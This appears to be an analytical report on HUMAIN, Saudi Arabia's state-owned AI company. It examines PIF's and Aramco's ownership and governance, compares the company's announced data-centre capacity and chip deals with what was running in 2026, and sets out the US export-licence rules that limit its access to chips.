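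When PIF and Aramco announced the closing, they did not say how many of HUMAIN's other directors each would appoint. With 51% of the votes, PIF can normally win any contested election of directors. An investor that pays billions for 49% usually bargains for protection against this, such as guaranteed seats or a veto over the budget and the issue of new shares. Aramco may have obtained such rights, which would be a better guide to its influence than the size of its stake. According to Al-Eqtisadiah's news report on the closing, *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026), both shareholders will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans. The English announcement is vaguer, saying that they will contribute assets, capabilities and talent.

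These publicly known posts establish who can give HUMAIN orders. Because the crown prince's conversations with Amin are not public, it is unclear how often he gives orders or whether he mostly leaves Amin alone. Economists consider leaving managers alone one of the conditions for a successful state company.

### What the owners have to publish

HUMAIN isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it doesn't have to publish regular results as listed companies do. The annual report that PIF (2026) published in August covers the whole fund. At $5.3 billion, HUMAIN would make up about 0.6% of the fund's assets, so it could do very badly without visibly affecting the totals.

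Aramco has to publish much more. Its 2025 annual report gives each director's pay to the riyal, and anyone can look up that al-Rumayyan's relatives owned 127,561 Aramco shares at the end of the year. The company also reported that it followed all the applicable governance rules of the Capital Market Authority, the Saudi securities regulator, except for a recommendation about a corporate governance committee, whose work it gives to another committee. (Al-Rumayyan joined the regulator's founding team in 2004 and headed its securities listing department.)

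These duties can reveal the terms of deals between state bodies. In 2024 SABIC, the chemicals group that Aramco controls, sold the steelmaker Hadeed to PIF. Aramco's *Second quarter and half year interim report 2025* (2025) records that PIF paid $0.85 billion of the price in the first half of 2025 and still owed about $0.5 billion. PIF's own announcements seldom give such detail. Aramco's 2025 report describes individual investments as small as $0.27 billion, so its accounts for 2026 may also reveal more about the HUMAIN purchase than either company has so far, perhaps including the value of the assets Aramco put in.

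Aramco's accounts may show little about HUMAIN's own performance. Under international accounting standards, a company with 49% of a business it doesn't control normally reports its share of the profit or loss as part of a single line. It has to give a fuller breakdown only if the investment is material, meaning large enough to affect investors' decisions. If HUMAIN lost $1 billion in a year, a severe loss for a company worth $5.3 billion, Aramco's share would be $490 million, or about 0.5% of the $93.4 billion Aramco earned in 2025. Aramco could reasonably judge that too small to report separately.

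### Whether Aramco can check PIF

A second large shareholder can restrain the first because it has money at risk, has a right to information, and can refuse to invest more. Whether Aramco will do this at HUMAIN depends on who inside Aramco has both a reason and the power to object.

Private investors have little ownership or control of HUMAIN. They own about 2.5% of Aramco, too little to elect a director even under cumulative voting, the system that favours them most. Cumulative voting lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate, but winning one of eleven seats still takes more than a twelfth of the votes, or about 8.3%.

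Aramco's private investors also have little at stake. If Aramco paid $1 billion too much for its stake in HUMAIN, PIF, as the other shareholder, would gain that $1 billion and lose $160 million through its stake in Aramco, for a net gain of $840 million. The government would lose $815 million through its direct stake in Aramco. Private investors would lose $25 million, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit when spread across all of them.

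The example also shows that the state has almost nothing to gain from cheating these investors, since it would have to move $1 billion to take $25 million from them. Nearly all the money would pass from the government's direct holdings to PIF. Invezz reports that Aramco supplies over half of the state's income, so the finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, has more reason than any other official to object to a bad price. He was on Aramco's board in 2025, but he serves in a cabinet headed by the crown prince, who also chairs PIF, which would gain from the deal.

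Aramco's independent directors are in a somewhat better position. In 2025 they held five of the eleven seats, and they included former heads of BP and HSBC. If al-Rumayyan had recused himself from a vote on HUMAIN, they would have been half of the remaining ten directors, and together they could have denied the deal a majority. They also have reputations outside Saudi Arabia to protect. But the state has enough votes to decide whether they keep their seats, and none of them owned any Aramco shares at the end of 2025. They probably wouldn't fight the crown prince's company over a sum equal to a week of Aramco's cash flow.

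Formal conflict-of-interest rules may not help much either. Aramco declared for 2025 that no director had a personal interest in its contracts, apart from pay. Such rules are meant to stop directors from enriching themselves, but Al-Rumayyan's conflict is between two public jobs. If anything, his personal financial interest was in Aramco, where he owned 3.63 million shares.

The year between the term sheet and the closing is weak evidence that Aramco bargained hard rather than just accepting PIF's terms. The lawyers could have finished sooner if one man had dictated the terms, but separating data centres and staff from an oil company also takes time, as does regulatory review.

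Aramco is more likely to act as a check on HUMAIN as a customer. It plans to run industrial AI on HUMAIN's infrastructure and has the staff to judge the quality of the service. Aramco had more than 200 AI systems in use by late 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. One of them, at the Fadhili gas plant, cut energy use by about 5% in a trial. Aramco puts the financial benefit of its AI at 9.8 billion riyals in 2025, almost exactly the cash it is paying into HUMAIN. That figure includes avoided costs as well as extra revenue, so it isn't profit, but a third party verifies the method. A company that measures its savings this closely would notice if HUMAIN's computing were late, slow or overpriced, and it could complain as a shareholder with 49% of the votes. The complaint would carry more weight if Aramco were also free to switch suppliers, but PIF and Aramco have not said whether it is.

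## Data centres and American suppliers: what was announced and what was built

In September 2026 HUMAIN planned to have more than 6,000 megawatts of computing capacity by 2034. The AI cloud it opened that month ran on 1.1 megawatts. Large data centres take years to build and HUMAIN was 16 months old, so the gap doesn't mean the plans are empty. But with so much still to be built, it matters what the partner in each deal supplies, who pays, and whether either side can withdraw.

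Data centre companies measure capacity by electrical power because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Some of HUMAIN's deals are stated in megawatts and others in numbers of chips, so comparing them requires a conversion.

### Turning chips into megawatts

If each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws p kilowatts, then n chips need

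n × p / 1,000 megawatts.

The power needed per chip, p, is roughly 2 kilowatts for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation in HUMAIN's first order. The companies' figures roughly agree. NVIDIA (2025) expected "several hundred thousand" chips to fill 500 MW, which would run 250,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. A later HUMAIN plan allots 14 MW to about 6,000 Blackwell chips, or 2.3 kilowatts each. The same plan allots 70 MW to about 21,000 chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin, or 3.3 kilowatts each.

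At 2 kilowatts, HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips need

18,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 36 MW,

and 3 GW, the target that PIF and Aramco published in November 2026, would run 1.5 million chips. With Vera Rubin chips the same 3 GW would run only about 900,000, though each would do more work. The number falls again if 3 GW is the power for the whole site. If cooling and other equipment took a quarter of it, for example, there would be room for about 1.1 million Blackwell chips.

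### Nvidia

Nvidia announced its partnership with HUMAIN on 13 May 2025, the day after HUMAIN's launch. HUMAIN would build data centres with up to 500 MW of capacity over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 Blackwell chips. Nvidia would supply the chips, the networking and some of the software. Nvidia wrote in its release that HUMAIN was "making a major investment", so HUMAIN was the customer and Nvidia was not investing. The release gave no price.

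Six months later, at an investment forum in Washington, HUMAIN (2025) announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need 1.2 GW, more than twice the power in the original plan, and in less time. But the total also included chips for data centres in the United States, where HUMAIN would work with Global AI, an American company. HUMAIN didn't say how many chips would go to each country, so the announcement may have added less to Saudi capacity than it seemed to.

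HUMAIN said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would be its partner in launching the first 18,000 chips, and that the two would develop a site of at least 500 MW. xAI would train future versions of its Grok models in Saudi Arabia and run them there for customers. In a separate release, HUMAIN described the deal as a framework agreement, which sets out what the companies intend and leaves firm commitments to later contracts.

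A customer for 500 MW would solve much of the coordination problem that supporters of state ownership describe, but the chip supplier seems to have done the coordinating. Kahn (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* that Huang told investors Nvidia's close partnership with xAI had made it possible to bring the project to Saudi Arabia. PIF's money and land probably made the kingdom attractive to xAI, but by Huang's account Nvidia made the introduction.

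On 22 October 2026, HUMAIN announced its latest expansion, of up to 84 MW. An American customer that HUMAIN did not name would get 50 MW of this, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). HUMAIN would start installing 14 MW of Blackwell chips before the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Vera Rubin chips would follow in 2027, with the American customer's 50 MW due in June and 20 MW for HUMAIN's own cloud due in July or August. Both Vera Rubin projects still needed final agreements.

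EconoTimes noted that HUMAIN hadn't said whether the 84 MW was additional to its earlier targets. Some of it appears not to have been. In September HUMAIN had said that its cloud would grow from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW by 2027, an increase of 34 MW. The 14 MW of Blackwell chips and 20 MW for the cloud in the October plan also add up to 34 MW. If this is the same 34 MW, only the American customer's 50 MW was new in October.

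### AMD, Qualcomm and Groq

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, announced its own HUMAIN deal in the same week of May 2025, for up to 500 MW over five years at a cost of $10 billion. It is hard to establish who would pay the $10 billion. The National (2025) called it an investment and reported that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had said AMD was investing in HUMAIN. The Decoder's *Nvidia will supply advanced chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain AI project* said it was unclear whether AMD was taking a financial stake or only selling chips.

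AMD also expected the collaboration to have "multi-exaflop capacity" running by 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. A modern AI chip can do several thousandths of that at the low precision AI models use, so AMD could probably meet its target with a thousand chips, which would account for less than 1% of the 500 MW.

In August 2026 HUMAIN and AMD began selling a much smaller product. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) describes a ready-made system for companies that are new to AI and don't want to invest in large-scale infrastructure. It is aimed at oil and gas, finance and manufacturing. HUMAIN can sell these systems without waiting for its big data centres, although each buyer might otherwise have rented space in one. HUMAIN also partners with Cisco, whose networking equipment connects the machines in a data centre.

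Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, joined in October 2025. Covington (2025), the law firm that advised it, wrote that HUMAIN was "targeting" 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026. Both systems are for inference. Groq, which supplies inference chips to Aramco's data centre, also agreed a partnership with HUMAIN that month.

Having several suppliers helps HUMAIN bargain over prices and delivery dates, and protects the company if one of them runs short. It protects HUMAIN much less from American export controls, because all four chip designers are American and their advanced chips need licences.

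### Amazon as partner and competitor

In May 2025, HUMAIN and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, agreed on a joint plan to spend more than $5 billion in Saudi Arabia. The plan covered AI infrastructure, AWS services and training, and centred on a group of data centres in Riyadh called the AI Zone. The companies didn't publish how much each would contribute.

In November Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) gave the AI Zone's planned size as up to 150,000 chips, a mix of Nvidia's and Amazon's own Trainium chips. HUMAIN's release from the same forum described all 150,000 as Nvidia chips. The difference affects Nvidia's sales and HUMAIN's claim that it is buying from a range of suppliers. Amazon's version is probably more reliable because Amazon will operate the chips.

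By September 2026 the plan had become more specific and apparently smaller. AWS and HUMAIN would make up to 50 MW available in the AI Zone by 2028, according to the Saudi communications ministry's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (MCIT, 2026). At 2 kilowatts each, the 150,000 chips in the November announcement would need 300 MW. The 50 MW would run 25,000, about a sixth of them, though the real number could be higher because Trainium chips may use less power. The 50 MW could also be a first stage, since Amin had called the AI Zone the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey", but it is the only part of the plan with a date.

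Amazon also has a separate Saudi project, which is easy to confuse with the AI Zone because the sums are similar. In March 2024, Amazon announced plans to invest $5.3 billion in an AWS region, a cluster of data centres that serves one area. The region was due to open in December 2026. Amazon promotes it to public bodies and regulated industries that want their data to stay in the kingdom, the same customers that HUMAIN's cloud is meant to attract.

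HUMAIN has therefore agreed to resell the services of AWS, a competitor, and gets a sales channel in return. In May 2026 HUMAIN (2026) announced that HUMAIN ONE, its platform for building and supervising AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human help), would run on AWS, which then had 39 data-centre regions, and be sold worldwide through Amazon's online marketplace. HUMAIN could hardly have reached foreign customers as quickly by building its own data centres abroad, but it now depends on Amazon to reach them.

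Owning the AI Zone's infrastructure may not give the Saudi state control over how it is used. Under the November plan, AWS would deploy and manage the chips. If demand for the chips exceeds supply, the contract between HUMAIN and AWS may determine who gets served first, and neither company has published it.

### The terms side by side

| Partner | What it brings | Who pays | Size | Date | Commitment |
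|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips, networking, software | HUMAIN | 18,000 chips first, up to 500 MW over five years | May 2025 | Partnership with projected figures |
| Nvidia | Chips | Not stated | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, partly in the US | November 2025 | Plan |
| Nvidia | Chips | Not stated | Up to 84 MW | October 2026 | 70 MW awaits final agreements |
| AMD | Chips and software | Unclear | Up to 500 MW over five years, $10 billion | May 2025 | Plan |
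| AWS | Chips, cloud services, management | Both, more than $5 billion | Up to 150,000 chips | May and November 2025 | Plan, with up to 50 MW by 2028 |
| Qualcomm | Inference systems | Not stated | 200 MW from 2026 | October 2025 | Target |
| Groq | Inference chips | Not stated | Not stated | October 2025 | Partnership |
| xAI | Demand for computing | Not stated | At least 500 MW | November 2025 | Framework agreement |

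Several of the releases warn that actual results may differ from forecasts. American companies attach such warnings to almost everything they say about the future, so the warnings alone are weak evidence of doubt. The words "up to" are more informative because they set a maximum but no minimum. A company that planned up to 500 MW and delivered 50 MW would still have kept to its plan.

Adding up the table would also count some capacity more than once. Nvidia's chips would fill part of the AI Zone and the xAI site, so the same megawatt can appear in both a chip supplier's announcement and a customer's. HUMAIN's building partners announce it too.

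### What was running

Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reported on 1 September 2026 that the cloud had 1.1 MW in operation and that customers were using more than 90% of it. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, 1.1 MW is enough for about 470 chips. These are not part of the 18,000 chips announced in May 2025, because the cloud uses HGX B300 systems, in which Nvidia packages its Blackwell chips differently from those in the announcement.

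The Ministry of Commerce was one of the first customers and uses the cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. In this case, the state did supply the early demand that a new data centre needs. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* took the 90% figure as confirmation that demand for data centre capacity exceeds supply, while calling the cluster a "small operational slice" of HUMAIN's commitments. The figure is encouraging, but it shows demand for about 1 MW, which a few government offices could fill. HUMAIN will need customers for more than a thousand times as much.

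Saudi Arabia's data centres, including those used for purposes other than AI, together ran at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026. IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a commercial press release that compiles the ministry's figures, attributes this total to more than 60 facilities, an average of less than 8 MW each. The xAI site alone would more than double the national total.

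HUMAIN's share of the 467 MW is not public. The AI cloud would account for about 0.2% of it, and may not be in the total because it opened later. HUMAIN's share could be larger, because the company took over SCAI in 2025 and has since received computing assets from Aramco. Nobody has published how much power those assets use.

| Capacity | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN's AI cloud, September 2026 | 1.1 MW | Running |
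| All Saudi data centres, early 2026 | 467 MW | Running |
| HUMAIN and DataVolt at Oxagon | 100 MW | Under construction |
| HUMAIN's Al-Saad site in Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender |
| HUMAIN's AI cloud by 2027 | 35.1 MW | Planned |
| Unnamed American customer, June 2027 | 50 MW | Awaiting final agreement |
| AI Zone with AWS by 2028 | Up to 50 MW | Planned |
| Data centre with Together AI | 250 MW | Planned |
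| Site with xAI | At least 500 MW | Framework agreement |
| National target for 2030 | 1,500 MW | Target |
| HUMAIN's target for 2030, as of September 2026 | 1,900 MW | Target |
| HUMAIN's target for 2030, as of November 2026 | 3,000 MW | Target |
| HUMAIN's target for 2034 | More than 6,000 MW | Target |

The best sign of progress is at Oxagon, the industrial city in the NEOM development on the Red Sea coast. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) announced the start of construction there on 31 August 2026. DataVolt, a Saudi data centre developer, plans a first phase of 360 MW, of which HUMAIN is helping to develop 100 MW. The campus would eventually reach 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

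In October, HUMAIN was looking for a contractor to design and build its Al-Saad data centre in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. At that price, the buildings for 3 GW would cost $30 billion.

The largest project is a 6 GW campus. HUMAIN had invited bids for its infrastructure by May 2026 (MEED, *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus*, 2026) and had chosen a contractor by late September. The contract is for "early contractor involvement" (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026), in which a builder helps with design and planning before the two sides agree on the full scope and price. This is real progress, but HUMAIN can sign such a contract without committing to build the full 6 GW.

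Other projects are still at the partnership stage. The American cloud company Together AI agreed to work with HUMAIN towards a new 250 MW data centre, according to Gad's *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom* (2026). HUMAIN also plans 250 MW with the Saudi contractor Al Moammar Information Systems, which could grow to 1 GW, Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). It is unclear whether these are the same 250 MW. In October 2025 the American investment firm Blackstone agreed that its data centre company AirTrunk would build data centres with HUMAIN, starting with about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

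### Why the target for 2030 changed

In November 2025, Amin gave a target of 1.9 GW by 2030. HUMAIN was still using that target in September 2026, along with one of more than 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, when Aramco completed its investment, the joint announcement that Abdel Azim reproduced gave 3 GW by 2030, without mentioning the lower figure or explaining the change. The 3 GW figure appears near the end, in the background paragraph about HUMAIN. An earlier passage, about what the deal will make possible, refers only to "plans to develop data centre capacity by 2030".

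Aramco's existing data centres can't account for the 1.1 GW increase in the target, which is more than twice what all the data centres in the country combined were using at the start of the year. Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash wouldn't cover the increase either. At the Al-Saad project's estimated price per megawatt, it would pay for about 260 MW of buildings, without any chips.

The two targets may instead count different things. Fortune described the September target as AI computing capacity, while the November target is for AI data centre capacity. If the first covers only the chips and the second includes cooling and other overheads, both numbers could describe the same plan. But those overheads would have to add 58% to the chips' power consumption, which is high for a new data centre. Or HUMAIN may have started counting its partners' sites. IT Business Net lists a December 2025 joint venture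 for up to 1 GW with center3, the data centre arm of the Saudi telecoms group stc. Adding that to 1.9 GW gives 2.9 GW.

HUMAIN's owners may also have become more ambitious after Aramco joined. None of these explanations involves capacity that already exists, and the higher target is harder to believe than the lower one. If HUMAIN opens only the capacity in its Nvidia plans that have dates, it would have opened about 85 MW by the end of 2027, including the American customer's share. It would then have to add about 600 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, or about 970 MW a year to reach 3 GW. Saudi Arabia as a whole added an average of 93 MW a year between 2021 and 2025.

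The national target is also odd, because it calls for 1.5 GW across all Saudi data centres by 2030, half of what HUMAIN alone now plans to have. The government may have set it before the AI boom and not updated it. Otherwise, the government is planning for much less capacity nationally than it expects from its own company.

### Energy, land and permits

Saudi Arabia claims it can run AI more cheaply than the United States, by 30% according to Kahn, because it has abundant solar, oil and gas and easier permits and construction. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026), DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, similarly cited the country's energy, connectivity and geography. He expected the country to become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years. Nanda has an interest in that forecast because he is building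 the data centres that would do the exporting.

Cheap electricity can explain only part of a 30% saving. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts all year uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,400 at an assumed American price of 8 cents each. AMD's plan, at $10 billion for 500 MW, implies a capital cost of about $40,000 for the same 2 kilowatts, or $8,000 a year if the equipment lasts five years. Electricity is then about 15% of the yearly total of $9,400, so even free electricity would save only that much. The rest would have to come from cheaper or faster building, because Nvidia's chips are no cheaper in Saudi Arabia.

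Getting chips running quickly may well be worth more than cheap power. On the same assumptions, chips that HUMAIN has bought but can't plug in lose about $670 in value every month. A delay of just over two months would cost as much as a year of free electricity would save.

The Saudi grid has enough electricity in total. It delivered 160.5 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025, according to IT Business Net, an annual rate of about 321. Running 3 GW continuously would take 26 terawatt-hours a year, or 8% of that. Getting the power to the site is harder. A developer needs a feasibility study, a capacity review, a connection point, a larger substation and the grid operator's final approval. The wait for transformers is two to four years worldwide.

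Companies bid in the first half of 2026 for two substations and a supply point that HUMAIN's data centres will need. If the winner ordered transformers at the end of 2026, they would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030. The supply point would have a capacity of 2,000 megavolt-amperes, which can deliver at most 2 GW. That would be just enough for the September target of 1.9 GW, but meeting the November target would require another gigawatt from elsewhere.

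State ownership probably helps HUMAIN get permits quickly, because its chairman is the crown prince and prime minister, but it can't make foreign factories deliver transformers sooner. The communications ministry also signed an agreement with HUMAIN in September 2026 to cooperate on developing AI infrastructure (MCIT 2026). Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Goldman that Gulf states have the energy, the capital and the "regulatory cut-through" that comes with authoritarian government. She meant this partly as a warning, because she worried about what would happen once they no longer needed the United States.

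Land seems to be HUMAIN's smallest problem. It has found sites in Riyadh and on the Red Sea coast, and one for a 6 GW campus, but even a cheap site is of little use without a power connection.

Amazon's two Saudi projects give no sign that working with state-owned HUMAIN has made building faster, though the comparison is loose because the projects differ in design and the AI Zone needs scarcer chips. Amazon's own region was due to open 33 months after its announcement. The AI Zone, which Amazon is building with HUMAIN, was announced in May 2025 and is to offer up to 50 MW by 2028. That would take 32 to 43 months, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of the year.

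### The drone strikes of March 2026

Geography, one of Nanda's three advantages, became a risk during the war between the United States and Iran. In early March 2026, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock described the attacks as the first in which a military had directly targeted and disrupted the data centres of a major American technology company. AWS moved its customers' computing to other regions and expected recovery to be "prolonged" because of the physical damage.

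HUMAIN told Bloomberg at the start of September that its timeline remained on track despite the war. Some evidence supports this. HUMAIN and DataVolt began construction at Oxagon that same week, and Amazon, whose buildings the drones had hit, said its Saudi region would open in December as planned. But HUMAIN has 1.1 MW running in its cloud and most of its sites don't exist yet, so being on track for 2030 is easy to claim. Whether the chips due in 2026 and mid-2027 arrive on time will be a better test.

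The war may affect customers more than construction. Hancock thought HUMAIN could struggle to secure long-term customers in the current climate. A company that rents computing in Riyadh now has to consider paying for a backup elsewhere, which would reduce the 30% saving. HUMAIN's plan for a single 6 GW campus adds to the problem because, at $10 million per megawatt, it would put $60 billion of buildings in one place, not counting chips.

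AWS kept its customers running by moving their work abroad, but HUMAIN can't do that for a ministry that chose it because the data would stay in Saudi Arabia. It would need spare capacity at a second Saudi site, far enough away that one attack would not disable both. Oxagon, on the opposite side of the country from the Gulf, could back up Riyadh, but only if HUMAIN keeps some of its chips there idle or ready to switch over. In September, customers were already using nearly all of the 1.1 MW in HUMAIN's cloud.

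## American export licences for HUMAIN's chips

HUMAIN needs the US Commerce Department's approval to import advanced American AI chips. The only approval the department has announced for the company covers the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips, which would use about 70 MW at 2 kilowatts each. HUMAIN's September 2026 target of 1.9 GW by 2030 would require roughly 27 times as many chips, and the 3 GW its owners announced in November about 43 times as many.

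### How the controls reach a Saudi buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. It classifies goods by what they can do and puts countries into lettered groups. Exporters of the most powerful AI chips need a licence to ship to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, which get better treatment. Group D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, the group for missile technology concerns, so exporters need a licence to ship these chips to HUMAIN there.

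BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. An exporter supplying a Chinese company's data centre in Riyadh would therefore need a licence because of both the data centre's location and its ownership.

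The executive branch decides whether to grant export licences. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), an analyst says that Congress therefore has limited direct power over them, although it can change the law behind them. The Commerce Department does not always decide alone. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written a major chip rule that BIS announced in November 2026.

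A licence can come with conditions. In 2024 BIS created a programme that gave foreign data centres advance approval to receive chips. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers and security, and that the host country's government had to promise to keep the technology safe. That promise is a weaker safeguard when the government owns the data centre, because the same people would be vouching for the company and running it.

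### From the diffusion rule to the first approval

HUMAIN started up as the United States was replacing one chip export policy with another. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, with easier terms for close allies. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of standing approval for data centre companies. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get approval to build almost anywhere, while those from most other countries could get it only for specified locations. HUMAIN would have been in the second group. The rule also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

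On 13 May 2025, the day after HUMAIN's launch, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, and Nvidia announced its partnership with HUMAIN. But BIS still required licences for exports to countries in group D:4, including Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia gained less from the change than countries outside the restricted groups. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia’s Humain* described that week's agreements as worth tens of billions of dollars and said they included chips that earlier administrations had restricted. The agreements were promises, and Nvidia still needed permission to ship the chips.

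The US took six months to approve the exports. According to Hancock, the approval came within hours of an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, where President Trump hosted the crown prince. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* confirms that HUMAIN and G42, the Emirati AI company, could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit applies to computing power, in which case chips from AMD or Qualcomm would also count towards it.

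The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. BIS was still discussing them with the companies and said it would monitor compliance, so it is unclear whether HUMAIN must exclude certain customers, admit American inspectors or report who uses its chips. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) lists the approval as in force, with no end date.

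The approvals were part of a wider bargain. The department said they followed AI partnership agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, including the Saudi agreement reached that month. In a statement on the same day, Yousef Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, mentioned Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories alongside the approval. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, called the American approach "Compute Diplomacy" and thought the approvals would set a precedent for later ones.

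HUMAIN will probably need another approval soon. Its first order was for 18,000 chips, and the expansion it announced in October 2026 involves about 27,000, for a total of about 45,000. Even if the 6,000 Blackwell chips in the October plan belong to the original order, the total is about 39,000. The other 21,000 are Vera Rubin chips, which are more powerful and would presumably each count as more than one Blackwell. Unless HUMAIN already has an unannounced licence, it would exceed its limit when the Vera Rubin chips arrive in mid-2027.

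### Chinese customers in Saudi data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an American chip could often rent one abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Riyadh could therefore get a licence for its chips and then rent them to a customer in Shanghai, unless the licence forbade it.

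A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or another country in group D:5. The requirement applies worldwide, including in A:5 countries.

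"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. One of HUMAIN's Blackwell chips does roughly 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is

15,000 × 4 = 60,000,

and the threshold is

12,000,000 / 60,000 = 200 chips.

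That is more than 40% of the roughly 470 chips that HUMAIN's cloud appeared to be running in September 2026, but only 0.6% of the 35,000 its approval covers. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so HUMAIN couldn't avoid the limit by spreading Chinese customers across several linked sites.

The rule also affects chips that have already arrived. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily seize chips in Riyadh, but it can refuse to license the next shipment. This is a serious threat to HUMAIN because it still has to buy almost all the chips it wants.

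Under the rule that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, HUMAIN's data centres will have to check whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. These checks could take time and lose HUMAIN customers, because it hopes to sell computing across Asia and Africa, where Chinese technology companies do a lot of business.

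### What the UAE has and Saudi Arabia lacks

The United Arab Emirates began with the same allowance of 35,000 chips for its national AI company. In July 2026 BIS moved the country from group D:4 to A:5. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the new terms, which are narrower than the designation suggests. Saudi Arabia still had no A:5 designation in September 2026.

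| Buyer of advanced chips | In Saudi Arabia, September 2026 | In the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Licence | No licence |
| National AI company | Licence for HUMAIN | No licence for G42 until 6 April 2027 |
| Other state-owned companies | Licence | Licence, unless BIS approves the company by name |
| Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and five other American companies | Licence | No licence |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the licence requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of buyers. The list includes government agencies but, as BIS specified, not state-owned corporations. If Saudi Arabia got the same terms, its commerce ministry could import chips without a licence, but HUMAIN, which runs the ministry's systems, would still need one unless it was added to the list.

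G42 and its affiliate Core42 are on the list only temporarily. If they don't "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on it. The commerce secretary would then decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't define a US company, so it is unclear whether G42 would need American majority owners, an American headquarters or both.

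BIS gave both political and technical reasons for the change. It credited the UAE with controlling its own sensitive exports and working closely with the American export control officer there. It also cited the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. HUMAIN could meet every security condition and still wait, because a similar case for Saudi Arabia would depend partly on its government's relations with Washington.

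### Whether American investors would help HUMAIN

Soliman argues that outside capital, and perhaps an American majority, would help HUMAIN and G42 keep their access to chips. The UAE rule strongly supports this argument, because BIS wrote American status into G42's terms. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sold there might end up elsewhere, but it also favoured American companies by exempting buyers with American headquarters or parent companies, subject to reporting.

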